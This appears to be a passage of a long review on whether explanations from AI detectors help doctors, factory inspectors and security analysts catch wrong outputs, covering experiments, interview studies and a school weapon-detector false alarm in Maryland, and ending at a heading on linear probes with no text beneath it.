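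The help was a bar chart of the model's predictions beside a similar recording from the training data. No group saw the chart alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the recording contributed anything. Participants would also have improved if they had ignored it and copied the tallest bar. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%, as it would if they were copying, but learning from good examples could also have raised it. The team also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and the model was probably more accurate on these than on routine ones.

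An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately. The surgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If Barnett's system worked in the same way, most of its 24-point gain came from the bar chart.

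### Marked regions and comparison images

In 2022, researchers gave 220 physicians in the United States eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI system. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents, who are still in specialist training. For each patient, the physician read a short history, opened the X-ray, and then saw the advice with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. The physician could accept, modify or reject the advice before giving a diagnosis. Six of the eight pieces of advice were correct and two were wrong, arranged randomly.

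The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw boxes around the regions of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the system had found it similar to the patient's.

| | Marked regions | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
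| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Marked regions led to clearly better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, and the experiment had little power to detect a real difference because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. Both groups did badly on these cases, and neither spent noticeably longer on them than on cases with correct advice.

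The researchers also measured how quickly each physician's diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice. Physicians who saw marked regions agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it, and warn that it could increase overreliance. The physicians seemed unaware of the effect, because the type of explanation did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis.

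One of the eight X-rays was normal, and the wrong advice for it was pneumonia, so this case resembles a false alarm. Physicians who saw a comparison image spent 30 seconds on this advice, and 11 of 28 correctly called the X-ray normal. Those who saw a marked region spent 16 seconds, and 6 of 28 did. These groups are too small to support a conclusion, but a larger experiment on false alarms would be worth running.

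With correct advice, marked regions helped radiologists only when the system's stated confidence was low, and helped the other physicians only when it was high. The researchers suggest this may be because high-confidence advice with a precise box sways non-specialists, while specialists distrust low-confidence advice that offers only a comparison.

A hospital can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, drawing tighter boxes when the stated confidence was high. Real heat maps often locate abnormalities less accurately than radiologists do, so a real detector might not produce the same benefit. The experiment compares two explanations, but it cannot show whether either is better than none, because every physician saw an explanation. It also cannot show how many of the wrong diagnoses the wrong advice caused, because no physician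 recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) meets all three requirements. In its two experiments, some people saw a score from 0 to 100 and others saw the same score with a heat map. A score below 90 meant the detector had flagged a possible problem.

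In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of defects they caught from 82.0% to 93.0%. Workers with heat maps followed correct scores more often (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled wrong ones more often (96.9% against 86.4%). Both groups took about five seconds per image.

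In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms, since the groups with and without heat maps both caught 90.4% of the lesions. With heat maps, radiologists followed correct scores more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled wrong scores less often (50.8% against 57.7%).

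Judging by the detector's published accuracy, the results on wrong scores depend on only five images in each experiment (two missed problems and three false alarms). For the factory, the percentages correspond to about 4 mistakes in 130 decisions with heat maps and 15 in 110 without. That difference is large, but it could reflect something peculiar to those five boards, and the drop among radiologists is even less certain.

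With heat maps, the radiologists' accuracy rose by 9.7 points when the detector was right and fell by 6.9 points when it was wrong. If these rates held more widely, the formula implies that heat maps would lower overall accuracy when the detector was right in fewer than about 42% of cases. A detector is well above that level when its users examine every X-ray, but it may be well below it when they see only its alarms. The detector for early cancer of the gullet, for example, had a precision of 3.5% at a realistic base rate.

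A heat map shows the worker where on the board a fault may be, whereas a score of 40 means only that something may be wrong somewhere. Senoner and colleagues say that the heat map contains no more information than the score and only makes the prediction easier to understand. This is true in that the heat map doesn't make the detector more accurate, but it does give the worker a location. For a worker with ten seconds per board, the location may be most of the benefit. A supplier could provide it as an ordinary output, without presenting it as an explanation of the model.

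### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Radiologists might overrule more wrong advice if the explanation plainly showed that the model was using the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

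Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues found that adding explanations did not reverse the drop. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the problem was visible in the explanations, which explicitly highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80.

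This experiment had an output-only group, wrong predictions and clinicians who treat such patients, so it is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a shortcut. An auditor who saw highlighted bones would suspect a shortcut and test for it. Someone looking for irrelevant highlighting can easily notice it, but nothing prompts a clinician with one patient to look. The clinician also has to infer that the irrelevant highlighting makes the prediction unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without help.

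The biased models made systematic mistakes, unlike a sound detector that is occasionally wrong. Explanations might help more with occasional mistakes, as they did in the factory.

### Security alerts and product defects

There is less research on security analysts. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to sort simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each person handled 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation. The first style displayed the confidence, and the second gave two or three sentences of text. The counterfactual style stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed the confidence, with text for those who wanted it.

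| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Text | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Every participant received some explanation, but the first row can serve as a rough baseline because a confidence display is close to a detector's bare output. Compared with that baseline, adding text raised the figure by 17 points. However, each figure is based on only 96 decisions, and the results do not separate correct recommendations from wrong ones.

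Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also counts how often people changed their minds after reading the explanation, and describes the 23% for the hybrid style as justified changes. But the measure counts any change, including one from a right answer to a wrong one. Novices sometimes accepted text uncritically, which suggests that some of the changes were from right to wrong.

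Another approach is to withhold the recommendation so that users cannot simply accept it. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects the information relevant to an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack, but does not say which type is most likely. In a test with 13 people, none of them security analysts, accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The assistant's selection of information could have contributed as much to these gains as the evidence for and against each attack. Experienced analysts, who already know which information to look at, might gain less.

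Stropeni and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck, which lists signs of product defects such as "hole" or "visible ink", with two systems that describe defects in text, Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT. In an online test, 32 participants saw product images, each with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct and whether the explanation was helpful. They gave 582 responses in total. An explanation counted as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the prediction incorrectly.

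| | Concepts | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| Misleading | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Neither | 23.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |

The low figure for misleading explanations is encouraging, but it is a share of all responses, not just responses to wrong predictions. If explanations mislead a third of the people who see a wrong prediction, a system that is wrong in 9% of cases would score 3%, and one that is wrong in 30% would score 10%. The test also had no group without explanations. Many participants could probably see a hole in a hazelnut without help, and the explanation would still count as effective if they called it helpful.

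### Written reasoning and cited sources

Large language models can explain their answers in fluent text, and two experiments published in 2026 tested such explanations on doctors. These models are not supervised detectors in the ordinary sense, but a supplier could attach the same kind of explanation to a detector's alarm.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone, and the others had help from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words.

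Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief answer. Part of this gain came from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason in steps and in 15 when asked for a brief answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three answer formats were equally right or equally wrong, the steps had no significant effect. In a regression that adjusted for correctness, the steps were still associated with higher accuracy. The reasoning itself may therefore have helped radiologists, but these results don't establish that it did.

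The list of diagnoses had a clearer and worse effect. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the brief answer, they adopted a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages people from considering others. However, the formats gave wrong diagnoses on different cases, which may explain some of the gap.

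A system can show its sources instead of its reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

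Chanda and colleagues then separated the cases in which the physician and the system disagreed. When the physician was wrong and the system right, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support the system, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and the system wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the system, but in 23 of 25 if none did.

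Nobody assigned the supportive sources at random, so this does not prove that they caused the switch. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Also, no group saw the answer without sources. Following a supportive source was still a reasonable policy, though physicians had little protection when it misled them. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found support, and 65.8% when they did not.

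### Types of explanation when the detector is right and when it is wrong

The results that separate right from wrong outputs can be set side by side, with the caution that the tasks and the people differed.

| Explanation | Compared with | Detector right | Detector wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map on circuit boards | Score alone | Followed 98.6% against 93.5% | Overruled 96.9% against 86.4% | Senoner and colleagues |
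| Heat map on chest X-rays | Score alone | Followed 82.1% against 72.4% | Overruled 50.8% against 57.7% | Senoner and colleagues |
| Marked region | Comparison image | Correct diagnosis 92.8% against 85.3% | Correct diagnosis 23.6% against 26.1% | Experiment with 220 physicians |
| Step-by-step text | Brief answer | Followed 91–94% against 81–90% | Overruled 70% against 69–75% | Spitzer and colleagues |
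| List of diagnoses | Brief answer | Followed 75–88% against 81–90% | Overruled 20–37% against 69–75% | Spitzer and colleagues |
| Source that seems supportive | Sources that do not | Switched to right answer 76.9% against 34.0% | Kept right answer 34.8% against 92.0% | Chanda and colleagues |

People made better use of correct outputs with every explanation in the first column except the list of diagnoses. They were clearly better at resisting wrong outputs only with the heat maps on circuit boards. The evidence for regions is mixed, and the task seems to matter more than the format.

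Examples did worse than regions when the advice was right, and about the same when it was wrong. That result comes from hand-picked images and applies less directly to Barnett's network, whose examples are part of its computation. The tests of concepts and confidence displays do not report decisions separately for right and wrong outputs, so how either affects overreliance is unknown. Ud Din and colleagues are more favourable to examples and concepts, which they associate with better decisions in several studies, but they warn that the evidence is methodologically fragile.

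### Whether cheaper checking prevents overreliance

Defenders of explanations can reply that an explanation prevents overreliance only if it makes the output easier to check, and that the failures all occurred because many explanations do not. Along these lines, Senoner and colleagues argue that heat maps let workers compare the detector's reasons with their own knowledge, and Spitzer and colleagues say the same of step-by-step reasoning.

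A simple model makes the reply more precise. Suppose a check costs k minutes of work, a wrong decision costs the equivalent of L minutes, and the person thinks that the detector is wrong with probability q. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

k < qL

Suppose accepting a wrong output loses 100 minutes (L) and an inspector thinks the output has a 2% chance of being wrong (q). A check is then worth up to two minutes of her time, so she would skip one that takes five minutes but do it if an explanation cut it to one. But an explanation can also make the output more convincing. If it lowers her estimate of q to 0.5%, a check is worth only 30 seconds, and she would skip even the one-minute check. Explanations therefore reduce overreliance when they shorten checks enough to keep them worthwhile despite any drop in suspicion.

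The factory result fits this well. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board, so they could check a marked spot by comparing it on both images. People recruited online with no factory experience gained almost as much from the heat maps as the workers did, 6.3 points of balanced accuracy against 7.7, which suggests the check was easy enough to require little expertise. Finding the marked spot on a chest X-ray is just as quick, but deciding whether a faint shadow there is a lesion is still hard. The physicians in Chanda's study could also easily check whether a source supported an answer, and they resisted nearly all the wrong answers that failed this check.

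Other results are harder to reconcile with the reply. Marked regions saved the 220 physicians about four seconds per case, but the physicians seem to have simply agreed faster, including with wrong advice. In the biased-model experiment, the highlighting did not help, although participants could have seen in a moment that the highlighted area was bone. And if Spitzer's radiologists had been checking the reasoning, they should have adopted correct diagnoses less often when the reasoning was wrong. They adopted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% of those with correct reasoning. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan, in which case they were not checking the reasoning.

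A more defensible version of the reply is that an explanation must make it easy to check the answer itself, such as whether the board has a defect. Checking that the explanation sounds reasonable, or that a source agrees with it, can substitute for this only when those are reliable signs that the answer is correct. This version accounts for the bone-density result, because noticing the bones reveals a fault in the model but leaves the diagnosis as difficult as before. It remains a hypothesis, since none of these experiments varied the effort of checking while holding everything else constant.

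The review by Ud Din and colleagues offers only indirect evidence, because it counts how many results point in each direction without combining effect sizes, and it does not sort explanations by how easy they are to check. In one relevant study it covers, clinicians accepted the wrong classification in 86% of deliberately misclassified cases despite having explanations. In another, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations of breast cancer advice were harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy. We would expect this from the reply if the extra detail made checking slower.

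Both studies in the review that reported better safety had added a safeguard. One used "frictional AI", and the other showed contrasting explanations, like opposing arguments in court. These designs aim to make people think before they accept an answer, rather than relying on them to check just because checking is easy. The extra thought takes time. A ten-second pause on each of the 10,098 alarms in the network example would add about 28 hours of work.

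## What operators and analysts say they need from an alarm

Security analysts, plant operators and intensive-care staff give similar answers when researchers ask what an alarm should show. They mostly want facts about the event, such as what set off the alarm, what is normal for this machine or patient, and what to do next. Fewer want to know how the model weighed its inputs. Most of these studies are small, and all of them record what people think would help them, which may differ from what actually helps.

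### Harmless causes that a detector cannot know about

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who said 99% of the alarms were false positives, which would mean a precision of 1%, as in the network example.

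According to the interviews, most of these alarms were benign triggers, where the detector correctly matched its pattern but the cause was harmless. For example, one customer sold a product called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because attackers use the command "drop table" to delete data. The analysts could not switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks.

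An attribution would not help with an alarm like this. It would correctly highlight the words "drop table", but the analyst needs to know that the customer sells tables, and the detector does not have that information. Other alarms concerned a customer whose traffic stopped on Fridays because its staff did not work that day, and a customer with a large outgoing connection to a company it had recently bought.

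Benign triggers may also explain why studies disagree about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues note that *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts could truthfully say this if they did not count benign triggers as false positives, although they would still have to check every trigger.

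Only two of the 20 people in the survey used machine-learning tools, so most of the complaints are about products that follow fixed rules, which vendors often keep secret. Alahmadi and colleagues quote one analyst who could not have "high respect" for an alarm that came without a reason. When the reason is missing, analysts have to inspect the raw network traffic, which they cannot read if it is encrypted. They thought better of alarms from rules they had written themselves for the particular network.

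Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. They found that even visible rules can be hard to follow, especially if the rules are complex or someone else wrote them. An interpretable detector may therefore be readable to its developer but not to the analyst who answers its alarms.

### What people want an alarm to include

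Mink and colleagues described four kinds of explanation to 18 participants: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the suspicious file or address. For each kind, 14 to 16 participants thought it would help. Such similar approval for all four is little evidence of which kind people need, especially since at most seven participants had used any one kind before.

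Ten people wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. For checking the model, they most often mentioned highlighted features (seven people) and confidence (six). For understanding the attack, they mentioned highlighted information and similar examples (five each), but nobody mentioned confidence. Mink and colleagues conclude that researchers have concentrated on explaining the model and neglected the event.

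Two later studies found similar preferences. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 security staff online and interviewed 24. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a detector of patient deterioration. The detector warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Five requests recur across the interviews.

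| Request | Security analysts | Intensive-care staff |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the alarm | The address, domain or file that set it off | The vital signs behind the prediction |
| What normal looks like | The machine's role and the user's usual behaviour | Trends over time and the patient's other conditions |
| Similar past cases | Earlier attacks and how colleagues handled them | The patient's own medical history |
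| Confidence | A score, with the data that support it | A range or a graded level of risk |
| The next step | An address to block or a device to isolate | A likely cause to investigate or a test to order |

Confidence scores need the most care. A security manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a score would mean more with some context about how the system produced it. One of Mink's participants suggested investigating by hand whenever confidence fell below 70%. That policy is safe only if the scores match how often the alarms are right, and they may not. Suppose a detector trained on data in which half the events were attacks gives an event a 92% probability of being an attack. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack in deployment, and the data are otherwise alike, the true probability is about 0.1%.

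Past cases can mislead if they are old or come from a different environment. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted examples only from the previous 90 to 120 days, because attackers change their methods. Another had found that examples from outside the customer's environment confused people.

Recommended actions are riskier than explanations because someone may carry them out. The participant who most wanted a list of addresses and ports to block also warned that giving such instructions "tends to be risky". Another participant saw little need for recommended actions because the centre already had approved procedures for each kind of alarm.

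Analysts also wanted to know how alarms relate to one another. Several serious alarms may be stages of one attack, such as a phishing email followed by someone gaining administrator rights, and a separate attribution for each alarm does not show this. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a timeline that links the related alarms.

Few people wanted all of this at once. Analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they would look first at the main finding and the immediate actions, and at feature scores later or not at all. The 20 published trust ratings, from ten analysts, rose with the amount of detail, averaging 4.8 out of 10 for explanations with little detail, 6.5 for a medium amount and 8.3 for a lot. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that trust falls when there is too much detail, but the ratings show no such fall. The evidence for overload is in the analysts' remarks about skipping long explanations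 when they are short of time.

### How often an explanation can be wrong

Fung and colleagues, whose experiment found that attributions often missed the component an attacker had changed, also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. The researchers showed participants a list of suspect components from an attack on a water plant and asked them to rate how useful such a list would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They varied the list's length and its omission rate, the share of attacks in which the list would leave out the component responsible. The table gives the average ratings, with omission rates in brackets.

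| Components listed | Low omission rate | Medium omission rate | High omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.86 (20%) | 2.00 (40%) | 1.29 (70%) |
| 5 | 4.14 (10%) | 2.57 (30%) | 1.57 (50%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (5%) | 2.86 (20%) | 1.57 (40%) |
| 20 | 4.43 (5%) | 3.14 (10%) | 2.14 (30%) |

A list of five suspects scored 4.14 or 1.57, depending only on how often it left out the true cause. A list of all 34 components always includes the true cause, but it scored only 2.43, presumably because it does little to narrow the search.

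A list of suspect components saves an engineer fewer checks as its omission rate rises. For a rough estimate, suppose the engineer checks the listed components in random order, and then the others if necessary. Without a list, finding the cause among 34 components takes 17.5 checks on average. With a list of five, it takes an average of three checks if the cause is on the list. If it isn't, it takes an average of 20, because the engineer checks all five and then an average of 15 of the other 29. The overall average is 4.7 checks at an omission rate of 10% and 11.5 at 50%.

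By this count, even the worse list saves a third of the work, but the operators rated it below the full list of 34. They may have been thinking of cases where the list is wrong and an engineer spends the first minutes of an attack checking five healthy components. Three of the seven complained about the work that false alarms cause, and two said operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate.

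The ratings may also depend on which rates the operators were comparing. An omission rate of 10% scored 4.14 for five components, when it was the lowest of the three rates, but 3.14 for 20 components, when it was the middle one. With only seven people, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by 0.29.

Fung and colleagues report that the medium omission rates roughly match those of their most accurate method, for one type of detector on one water plant. The operators rated lists with those rates between 2.00 and 3.14. Fung and colleagues describe such lists as moderately useful, but only the list of 20 scored above 3. To reach the 4.14 rating, a supplier would have to cut the omission rate for a list of five suspects from 30% to 10%. A detector's accuracy figures do not include this rate, so a buyer has to ask for it separately.

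### When a relevant explanation makes up for a wrong output

Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and included evidence. They give no survey percentages to support this, but cite one analyst who thought that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it.

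It is reasonable for analysts to forgive errors more readily when the explanation is good. They can check evidence but not a bare score, so a mediocre detector that shows its evidence may be more useful than a slightly better one that doesn't. But an explanation can seem relevant even when the output is wrong. In the skin disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, for example, sources seemed to support wrong answers. Analysts who forgive errors when the explanation is good may therefore be least careful with the errors that are hardest to notice.

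The analyst's estimate also leaves out the time lost to wrong information. If correct information saves four minutes and wrong information wastes ten, information that is correct 60% of the time loses 1.6 minutes per alarm on average. Experience will correct the estimate only if analysts find out when they were wrong, and they may never learn that an alarm they dismissed was a real attack.

Intensive-care staff were similarly tolerant of faulty explanations. Rahman and colleagues showed them two real cases in which the detector had correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate, each explained by two methods. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's warning system, but none of the other method's factors did. The staff were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the prediction was right.

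This makes sense if the alarm only prompts someone to examine the patient, which is how most participants said they would use it. Choosing a treatment based on the explanation would be more dangerous. Twelve of the 14 also said they trust a system more when it agrees with their own reasoning, so an explanation could increase their trust just by matching what they already believe. The prediction was correct in both cases, so the study cannot show whether a plausible explanation would have led them to accept a wrong prediction.

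### What operators, responders and auditors need

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, propose different explanations for different readers. Their example is a system that examines drone images and reports anything unusual, such as a person standing in the middle of a road.

| Reader | Question | Explanation |
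|---|---|---|
| Operator who monitors the images | Why is this abnormal? | What the system observed, what it expected, and its confidence |
| Responder in the field | What is happening, and what should I do? | A short summary, the possible consequences and recommended steps |
| Auditor | Did the system reach this decision in a valid way, and does it comply with policy? | The inputs, the criteria and the steps that led to the decision |

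The team developed this proposal with a few researchers, developers and managers, but the interviews with security analysts partly support it. Analysts who sort incoming alarms told Rastogi and colleagues that they wanted a short summary and a recommended action. Those who investigate incidents wanted an account that connected several alarms. The most senior analysts, who hunt for hidden attackers and improve the detection rules, wanted to see how the model worked internally and how uncertain its outputs were. Only four of the 24 people interviewed were in this group.

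The intensive-care study seems to contradict this finding about seniority, since its participants thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. This may be because a senior doctor at a bedside has to decide quickly and can often judge the patient without help, while a senior security analyst may spend days on one investigation. Experienced analysts also had little use for basic guidance. Seniority alone is therefore a poor guide to how much detail a reader wants, and a supplier should ask what the reader has to do and how long they have.

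Managers are another audience, and Kokulu and colleagues found that managers and analysts disagree about problems in their own centres. One participant in Mink's study valued confidence scores because they are easy to communicate to business people, but no participant thought the scores helped them understand an attack. A manager who buys a detector for its clear scores may therefore leave the analysts without the information they need.

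The evidence on auditors is the weakest, because none of these studies interviewed auditors as a group. The closest evidence comes from analysts in senior and reporting roles, who told Rastogi and colleagues that they needed to trace and reproduce explanations. The paper recommends recording when each explanation was produced and the model version, settings and training data used.

Nejadgholi and colleagues consider explanations that a language model writes after the detector has made its decision. They acknowledge that these explanations tend to be more plausible than faithful. A responder can check a plausible summary against the scene, but an auditor who wants to know how the detector made its decision needs a record from the detector itself.

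### Requests for information that people already have

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested what analysts can do with the information they have. In April 2025, they gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. The analysts had their usual tools and about five minutes per case. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why.

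The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, but calling every alarm false would have been right in 48, because four of the six cases were false alarms. They gave a correct reason for only 22 of the 60. In a case where a developer's ordinary work had set off the alarm, 11 analysts recognised a false alarm but only one could explain it. The marking was strict, as answers such as "everything is normal" did not count, and some analysts may have understood more than they had time to write.

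Afterwards, many of the analysts blamed missing information, such as what a machine was for or who owned an address, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's equipment database. Putting the relevant fact next to the alarm would be more useful than adding data to a screen that analysts already found hard to search. The analysts gave their best explanations, eight correct out of 12, in a case where they could look up an address and see that it belonged to the centre's own security scanner.

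Moosmann and colleagues suggest that the analysts often decided by intuition. If so, the analysts probably give interviewers an incomplete account of the information they use. People can also misjudge which explanations help them, as the 220 physicians in the chest X-ray experiment seem to have done.

A designer who gives analysts what they ask for still has to measure whether their decisions are correct. Rastogi and colleagues ran a small pilot of explanations tailored to the analyst's role, and the average time per alarm fell from 4.1 minutes to 3.3. The paper does not report how many decisions were correct, so the analysts may have saved time by dismissing real attacks.

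## Experience with detectors in use

Staff who respond to alarms from deployed detectors have other work to do, and their mistakes have consequences, so their experience is a harder test of an explanation than most experiments. Little evidence of this kind has been published. Much of the detail comes from incidents serious enough to be investigated, which provide little information about the alarms that people handled well.

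### A false alarm at a Maryland school

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn surrounded four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A weapon detector had raised an alarm about one of them, who was holding a bag of crisps. The detector, from the company Omnilert, monitors more than 7,000 of the school district's cameras and raises an alarm when an object looks like a firearm.

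According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, trained staff in the district's school safety department should review each alert, validate or cancel it, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations for information only. The statement also gives a timeline of the evening.

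| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety managers and an official from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station because school hours are over |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

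Omnilert's staff saw the image before the school district did. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, the company says that the image closely resembled a gun and that it verified and forwarded the image within seconds. The false alarm therefore passed one human check before a second caught it.

According to the official timeline, the reviewers cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal's call and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Some accounts make this order unclear. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, about a lawsuit the four students brought in November 2026, mentions the police search before the cancellation.

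The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the footage to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation. The official timeline does not record whether the principal had read the cancellation notice.

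### Whether a better explanation would have stopped the police

A heat map would probably not have helped the principal. The district's reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes, and the principal then passed on an alarm they had already closed. A box around the supposed gun might have made the screenshot more convincing. In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who saw marked regions agreed with the advice faster, even when it was wrong.

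Better evidence could have helped Omnilert's staff at the first check, which they made in seconds from an image. WTOP's *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026) describes a rival product, VOLT AI, whose reviewers can replay a few seconds before and after the flagged image. A clip of someone eating crisps might have led Omnilert's staff to dismiss the alarm before it reached the school. VOLT AI's chief executive told WTOP that its system would never make the Kenwood error because a person verifies each incident, but police came to Kenwood even though people had checked that alarm too.

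The police most needed to know that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. By the time the first officer arrived, the message described a person with a weapon rather than an object that might be a gun. It no longer conveyed the detector's uncertainty or mentioned that three people had looked at the image and dismissed it. A screenshot can easily omit such facts because it does not update when someone cancels the alert. The system could print "not yet reviewed" on every image, or send images to principals only after the review. The second option would delay the warning by a minute or two in a real attack.

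An explanation of the detector did matter afterwards, when the boy's family and others suspected racial bias. The Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found no bias and concluded that the detector had reacted to the student's hand movement, not the bag. EASA's aviation guidance recognises that accident investigators need this kind of explanation. However, determining whether a detector flags black pupils more often than others requires false alarm rates for each group, because the reason for one alarm can't show this.

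In 2025, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed". In November 2026 it told TMZ that the episode should not have happened, and that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The district still uses the detector in all its schools. After the incident, it promised to add reminders about the alerts to annual training and to have administrators take concerns directly to senior officials. The police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These steps rely on people remembering the rules under pressure, and they don't change what an alert shows or who receives it.

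The case is weak evidence about how well the detector works in general. The joint statement mentions examples of the system helping to prevent bad outcomes, but it gives no count of alarms, real guns or misses. With 7,000 cameras, even one false alarm per camera per year would mean about 19 a day. CBS News also reports that an Omnilert system failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. Explaining alarms would not help in such a case, because the system raised no alarm.

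### Linear probes that watch AI models

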